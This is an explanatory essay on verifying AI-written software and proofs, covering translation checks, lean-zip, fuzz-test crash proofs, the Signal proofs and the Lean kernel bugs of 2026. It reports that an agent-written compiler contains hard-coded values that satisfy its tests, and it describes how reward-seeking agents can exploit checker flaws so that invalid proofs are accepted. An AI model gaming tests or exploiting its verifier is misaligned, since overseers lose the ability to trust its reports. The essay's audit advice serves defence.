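Across the eleven systems, the checks accepted 86 defective translations. In 81 of them, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. VERT marked the hexagonal function as passing both of its checks, but its model checker ran the Rust on the fixed value 12, allowed only 0 and 1 for the copy of the C, and never reached the line that compares the results. The same was true of all 90 of VERT's recorded passes from this kind of check. A team that uses a model checker should therefore test it on a translation with a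 known error and confirm that the checker rejects it.

Some checks ran a suitable input but looked at only part of the result. One of SACTOR's tests printed a failure message but returned the exit code for success, and SACTOR read only the exit code. FLOURINE's fuzzer, by contrast, rejected all six defective files, but the researchers published those files instead of the versions it had accepted.

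Many defects, including about half of ACTOR's 57, came from small differences between the languages. For instance, C's standard functions for reading numbers accept a space before the number, but Rust's usual parser rejects it. Other defects changed what the program does. C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, which prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when the user requested the last three bytes.

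The true number of defects is probably higher than 160, because the tests miss some bugs. They caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs that Hassnain planted in translations, depending on the system. Several of the translators date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models translate C. They are better evidence of how well the checks work, because a stronger model does not improve the checks.

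### A compiler written by agents

Existing software often comes with tests that an agent can use as a target. In early 2026, Anthropic had a group of agents write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the compiler can compile a working Linux kernel and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. The essay also criticizes the compiler for containing hard-coded values that satisfy its tests, and predicts that it will not generalize.

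The criticism is plausible, but memorized answers alone could not compile Linux. It is harder to determine how the compiler handles programs that nobody used during its development. Differential testing can help here too, by generating random C programs without undefined behavior, compiling each with both the new compiler and an established one, and comparing what the compiled programs do.

### Rebuilding games from their machine code

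Decompilation reconstructs source code from a compiled program. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes matching decompilation, in which the new source must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. The author used Claude Code on a Game Boy Advance game from 2001 and, with help from two other people, had matched 51% of the game's code at the time of writing.

A complete match is as strong as a proof of equivalence, because identical machine code on the same hardware behaves identically on every input. It also avoids the ambiguity of undefined behavior, since the original compiler has chosen one result. The check is fast and can work on one function at a time, so the task suits an agent well.

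This kind of project used to take several people years of work, even for a game of moderate size. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work so much easier that decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced its closure on October 15, 2026. Its administrator complained that people were using AI to "finish" other people's projects and rushing out barely working versions for new platforms.

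Those poor versions can still match because many different source files compile to the same bytes, so a match does not show that the names and structure make sense. Nor does it guarantee that the source will behave the same when compiled for another machine. A different compiler may treat an overflow differently, and the new machine may lack hardware that the game relies on. A port therefore needs its own tests against the original game.

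### Optimizing a program while keeping a proof

An optimizer does not always have to preserve every output. lean-zip, a project led by Kim Morrison, is a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean. A general-purpose Claude model wrote a readable first version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved that decompression recovers the original data. In simplified notation, the main theorem was:

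size(data) < 2³⁰ → decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

It holds for all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB) and for every compression level. The size limit was there only to make the proof easier. Lean (2026) presents a later version that replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller can set.

With this theorem in place, agents could look for faster versions in a loop:

1. An agent changes the code.
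2. Lean checks the proof against the new code. If the proof fails, the agent has to repair it or give up the change.
3. A benchmark measures whether the new version is faster.

The theorem allows more optimisations than a requirement to match the old output would. A compressor saves space by replacing repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy. A faster search for repeats may choose different copies and so produce different compressed bytes, but the change is acceptable if decompression still recovers the original data.

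In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) reports that lean-zip compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster than lean-zip, and lean-zip used more memory.

The theorem does not cover speed or memory use, or require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. Two functions that each return their input unchanged would satisfy it, although no other program could read the result as a zlib file. A tester can check compatibility by compressing files with lean-zip and decompressing them with the original zlib, then doing the reverse.

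The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself, not to damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. However, a 156-byte ZIP file that gave an enormous size for its contents made the program run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the archive reader, which had not been proved correct.

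If the exact output matters, the theorem can require it. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write the fastest program they could for a children's counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" replaces multiples of both. A few lines of Lean define the correct output. The agents wrote 1,053 lines of processor instructions and proved that, under a formal model of the processor and Linux, the program prints exactly those bytes with up to 64 threads. Its slowest run produced 334 GB per second. The best human-written program had reached 224 GB per second on an older processor, and was also slower than the agents' program when both ran on the newer processor.

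Microsoft also uses Lean proofs for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. A tool called Aeneas translates the engineers' Rust code into Lean, and the team adapts the proofs when the engineers rewrite code for particular processors. AI helps write the proofs, but experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

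## What a checked proof takes on trust, with two verifications of compiled software

Even when the specification is right, a machine-checked proof depends on software and assumptions that it does not cover. These form the trusted base, all of which must be right for the proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. Engineers cannot eliminate the trusted base, but they can choose what goes into it, keep it short and publish it.

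### The parts of a trusted base

Even when a C program has been proved to sort every list correctly, someone who runs the compiled program on a laptop relies on all of the following.

| Part | How a fault there can undermine the proof |
|---|---|
| The proof assistant's kernel | It accepts an invalid proof |
| Axioms, the statements assumed without proof | Two of them contradict each other, so everything becomes provable |
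| The theorem and its definitions | "Ordered" has a definition that every list satisfies |
| The formal semantics of C | Signed addition wraps around in the model, but real C leaves overflow undefined |
| Compiler, assembler and linker | They turn correct source code into wrong instructions |
| Processor and operating system | They behave differently from what the proof or the compiler assumes |
| Build process | The program that users install is not the one in the theorem |

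Two projects from before AI could write such proofs show how much work the proofs took and where bugs could remain. One is seL4, an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware (the kernel of a proof assistant is unrelated). The 20 person-years of work mentioned earlier produced about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the startup code and the hardware were correct. In 2013, researchers proved that the compiled kernel matched the C code for one family of processors, so on those processors the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct.

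The seL4 proof still relied on the hardware working correctly. In 2018, the Meltdown attack showed that many Intel processors let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. seL4's developers had to add a defense for those processors, although nothing in the proof was wrong.

The other project is CompCert, the C compiler mentioned earlier, whose proof is in Rocq. For any C program whose behavior is well defined, the proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves in a way the source code allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts CompCert among the first major successes in verifying large software. CompCert took roughly six person-years.

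In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. The errors they found in CompCert's translations came from outside the proof. Some were in the compiler's first stage, which had no proof then. Others came from the processor model, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced some instructions that the assembler had to reject. After CompCert's developers fixed these errors, the testers used about six years of processor time and found no program that it compiled wrongly. The other compilers all had errors in stages corresponding to those that CompCert's proof covers.

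### Proving properties of the binary

A binary is the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. A theorem about the binary does not rely on the compiler being correct, because the proof would fail if a compiler error produced wrong instructions. However, the trusted base then includes a formal machine model, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory, and what the operating system does when the program makes a system call to read a file or exit.

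Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a second advantage: a project that works on source code needs a model of every programming language it covers, but those languages all compile to the same machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the method also covers hand-optimized machine code. In October 2026, Leip's company, Zellic, published what it believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program, including the standard C library built into the program. x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, is much harder to model than RISC-V.

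The machine model has to be right in small details, such as what happens when a program divides 7 by 0:

| Processor family | Result |
|---|---|
| RISC-V | −1, and the program continues |
| AArch64, used in most phones | 0, and the program continues |
| x86 | The processor raises an error, and the operating system normally stops the program |

A RISC-V model that gave 0 here would make some false statements provable. Engineers can look for such errors by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip.

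The table also shows why a proof about one binary does not carry over to another. A program that divides by zero may run to the end on RISC-V and crash on x86, even though both binaries come from the same source code. Changing the compiler version or a compiler setting also produces a different binary, which needs its own proof.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used this approach on 123 open-source libraries. As Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains, they turned existing tests into proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. Each project supplies small entry points, functions that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library. A typical one looks like this:

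```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Besides serving as a fuzz test, this function can define a theorem that covers all inputs up to a limit:

∀ data. size(data) < 64 MB → the program exits normally on data

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved such a statement for 239 entry points. A normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

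OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, describes the process:

1. Compile the library and its test into a RISC-V program.
2. Automatically convert the test into a formal specification.
3. Have Claude prove in Rocq that the program meets it.

A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free until someone fixes the bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, including one for a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof about a repaired library does not protect people who still run the old version.

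Reports disagree about the size of the proofs. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, give a total of 180 million lines, while Keles mentions a billion. OpenNET also gives about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions. If all 239 proofs were that size, they would total about 143 million lines, so 180 million is much more plausible than a billion for the crash proofs. The 600,000-line proof has about 33 lines per instruction. This ratio isn't directly comparable to seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of C, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions.

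Using the fuzz tests meant that nobody had to write 239 specifications by hand. The theorems all have the same form, so a reviewer who understands one can read the others quickly. But the theorems cover only crashes. If `parse_document` ignored its input and returned immediately, it would still satisfy its theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover library functions that the test never calls, or inputs of 64 MB or more. OpenNET lists three further gaps in the model: multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and malfunctioning hardware.

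The project also proved some stronger properties. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that the interpreter matches a formal semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

That semantics is part of the trusted base, because nobody has proved that it describes CPython correctly. The researchers therefore tested this assumption by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

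### AlphaProof Code and Signal's messages

A program that never crashes can still give away its users' secrets. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about secrecy itself, for the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt conversations. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe three main components:

- An agent that writes specifications in Lean under human guidance.
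- A formal semantics of AArch64 machine code.
- A team of agents that write proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the binary they verified was a small command-line program rather than the Signal app. The program is linked with libsignal, Signal's reference implementation of its protocol, and it sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. Libsignal's code was unmodified, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the result as the first to connect security guarantees for a whole protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

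The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet. In PQXDH, two users agree on a secret key using both ordinary cryptography and a method designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. It is meant to provide forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes secure again after the users exchange new keys.

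Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof, which make different assumptions about cryptography. A symbolic proof treats it as perfect. An encrypted message is a term enc(k, m), and the attacker can work only with fixed rules such as

dec(k, enc(k, m)) = m

Without the key k, the attacker learns nothing about the message m. The model has no weak ciphers, lucky guesses or partial leaks.

A computational proof allows the attacker to run any efficient algorithm and limits the probability of success. Such theorems often have the form

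ε(protocol) ≤ n · ε(primitive) + δ

where ε(primitive) is the chance of breaking one of the underlying methods, n grows with the number of sessions or messages, and δ is a very small number. If n is 2²⁰ (about a million) and ε(primitive) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the first term is 2⁻⁸⁰. The theorem doesn't show that ε(primitive) is small. Cryptographers assume this because nobody has found a way to break the method.

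EconoTimes describes what each kind of proof established:

| | Computational proofs | Symbolic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Has only classical computers | Has a quantum computer in the future |
| Cryptographic methods | Secure under stated assumptions | Perfect |
| Properties | Confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy, post-compromise security | Secrecy of the handshake |

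The guarantee against a quantum attacker is thus narrower than the one against a classical attacker, and rests on the more idealized model.

The proofs do not cover key generation, although every security property depends on unpredictable keys. In 2006, a change to Debian Linux's version of the OpenSSL library left only about 33,000 possible keys of each type and size, and nobody noticed until 2008. A proof that assumed a randomly chosen key would not have revealed this. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists other gaps: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, and side channels, such as the timing leaks described earlier. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the work did not cover its software.

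The team found no new flaws in the code the proofs covered. To check that the theorems could detect real bugs, they put two previously fixed bugs back into test binaries. The system then proved that each binary violated one of the symbolic security theorems, which is better evidence than a failed proof would be. Like mutation testing, this shows that the theorems are not trivial. However, the developers chose the two bugs, and both tests used symbolic theorems, so they provide little evidence about the computational ones.

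The work took four weeks. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that human experts decided what to prove and that Signal's staff commented on the method. The paper puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines. The summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million", but the paper is the better source. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine semantics, or one trusted line for about every 250 lines of proof.

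The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. This helps reviewers decide where to start, but they still need to read all 26,000 trusted lines, because an agent may not flag its own misunderstanding.

### The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026

Nobody can read 6.5 million lines of proof, let alone 180 million, so both projects depend on the kernel that checked their proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that a language model's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a small checker. This is still a reasonable view of accidental mistakes, but in July 2026 people working with AI found two ways to deliberately get an invalid proof accepted.

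Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean project released a fix on July 22. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program inside the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain such programs, since tactics are programs that run while Lean compiles a file. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker in that position already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

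The second bug was more serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes an account by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should never be provable. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

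The bug was in the kernel's handling of certain data types. The following definitions illustrate the two features involved:

```
inductive Tree (α : Type) where
  | node : α → List (Tree α) → Tree α

structure Tagged (α : Type) where
  value : Nat
```

`Tree` is a nested inductive type, because each tree contains a list of smaller trees. In `Tagged`, α is a phantom parameter, which means that it is part of the type's name but the data is only a number. Both definitions are harmless, but the kernel's checks were incomplete for nested types that involved phantom parameters, and a carefully built definition could get around the type checker.

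Lean's recommended tool for catching dishonest proofs, comparator, did not stop this because it has the kernel check the exported proof again, which repeated the kernel's mistake. nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug but had another, since fixed. According to the Lean release notes, a single proof could exploit both. Openwall (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the Collatz file too.

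A second checker therefore protects much better against accidental errors than against a deliberate search for flaws. Two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on an ordinary proof, but an agent rewarded for every accepted proof can look for one that both wrongly accept. Openwall quotes de Moura as expecting more such cases because AI is so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

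Kumar's file attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that some file parser never crashes would attract much less. But once developers have fixed a kernel, anyone can use it to recheck every stored proof, and the valid ones should still pass. So the July bugs are a reason to recheck proofs, especially those from untrusted sources, but not to discard them.

Parts of Lean outside the kernel can also fail. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited an error outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The company found the error while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

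### How to audit a machine-written proof

An audit needs a locked copy of the theorem and its definitions from before the agent started, like the one in the vericoding loop described earlier. When the proof is finished, the auditor can go through these steps:

1. **Compile it in isolation.** A Lean file can run arbitrary code, so the auditor should use a sandbox, which keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the job needed one with 96 cores and 500 GB.
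2. **Compare the theorem with the trusted copy.** comparator does this automatically.
3. **List the axioms.** In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name shows what the proof assumes. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms. The name `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and any other addition needs an explanation.
4. **Replay the proof with an independent kernel.** The Lean release notes confirm that some kernel bugs also affect comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. de Moura mentions a public site where people can submit kernels of their own.
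5. **Read the definitions.** No checker can do this step, because a wrong definition is still valid Lean.

The comparison in step 2 can fail even when no one is dishonest. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code included the main theorem.

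Step 5 can take longer than all the others. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert will notice this error in a statement two lines long. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions spread across more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

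According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's proof exists. A proof does rule out some errors. If the definitions left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and would have no valid proof. But if they let in something extra, the theorem would be weaker and might still be provable. The same is true of program contracts, so the errors most worth looking for are definitions that are too permissive.

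Errors of this kind also occur in verified software. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the developers of the cryptographic library libcrux, reported three bugs in libcrux's verified code. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant encryption standard.

Software can make it easier for people to review what a proof takes on trust. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a proof about VEIL, a system from one of the company's papers. The team found no shortcuts in Claude's work, but a mistake in the trusted base had made one theorem weaker than the claim in the VEIL paper. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool to present the material to human reviewers, and recommends building one as early as possible. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper, and found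 a real bug.

### Whether to call software "formally verified"

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" because verification covers particular properties of a program, and the phrase leaves out which ones. Keles finds a bug report easier to trust than a claim of verification. Anyone can run the failing input and see the result, but a mistake in a definition, a machine model or the prover can invalidate a proof without anyone noticing.

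The phrase "formally verified" did less harm when proofs took a lot of work. People assumed that the developers of seL4 and CompCert had not spent years proving something trivial, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Even so, Keles points out that both systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is far more than researchers can review in this way.

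One reply is that reviewers can ignore the proofs and read only the trusted base, if it is short and public. For the Signal project, they would read 26,000 lines instead of 6.5 million. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 130 hours, which is feasible for software that protects so many conversations. Much of the work would not need repeating, since later proofs can reuse a good model of AArch64.

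Keles agrees that reducing the trusted base is the simplest way to make such claims checkable, and credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs. But Keles considers the remaining base huge, because it includes models of the processor and the Linux process. Publishing 26,000 lines doesn't mean anyone outside the project has read them, so it matters who has reviewed the trusted base as well as how long it is.

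Keles's proposed wording takes little effort to adopt. Instead of calling a library formally verified, its developers could write, "In this RISC-V build, this fuzz test exits normally on every input under 64 MB, assuming that Rocq's kernel and our models of the processor and Linux are correct."
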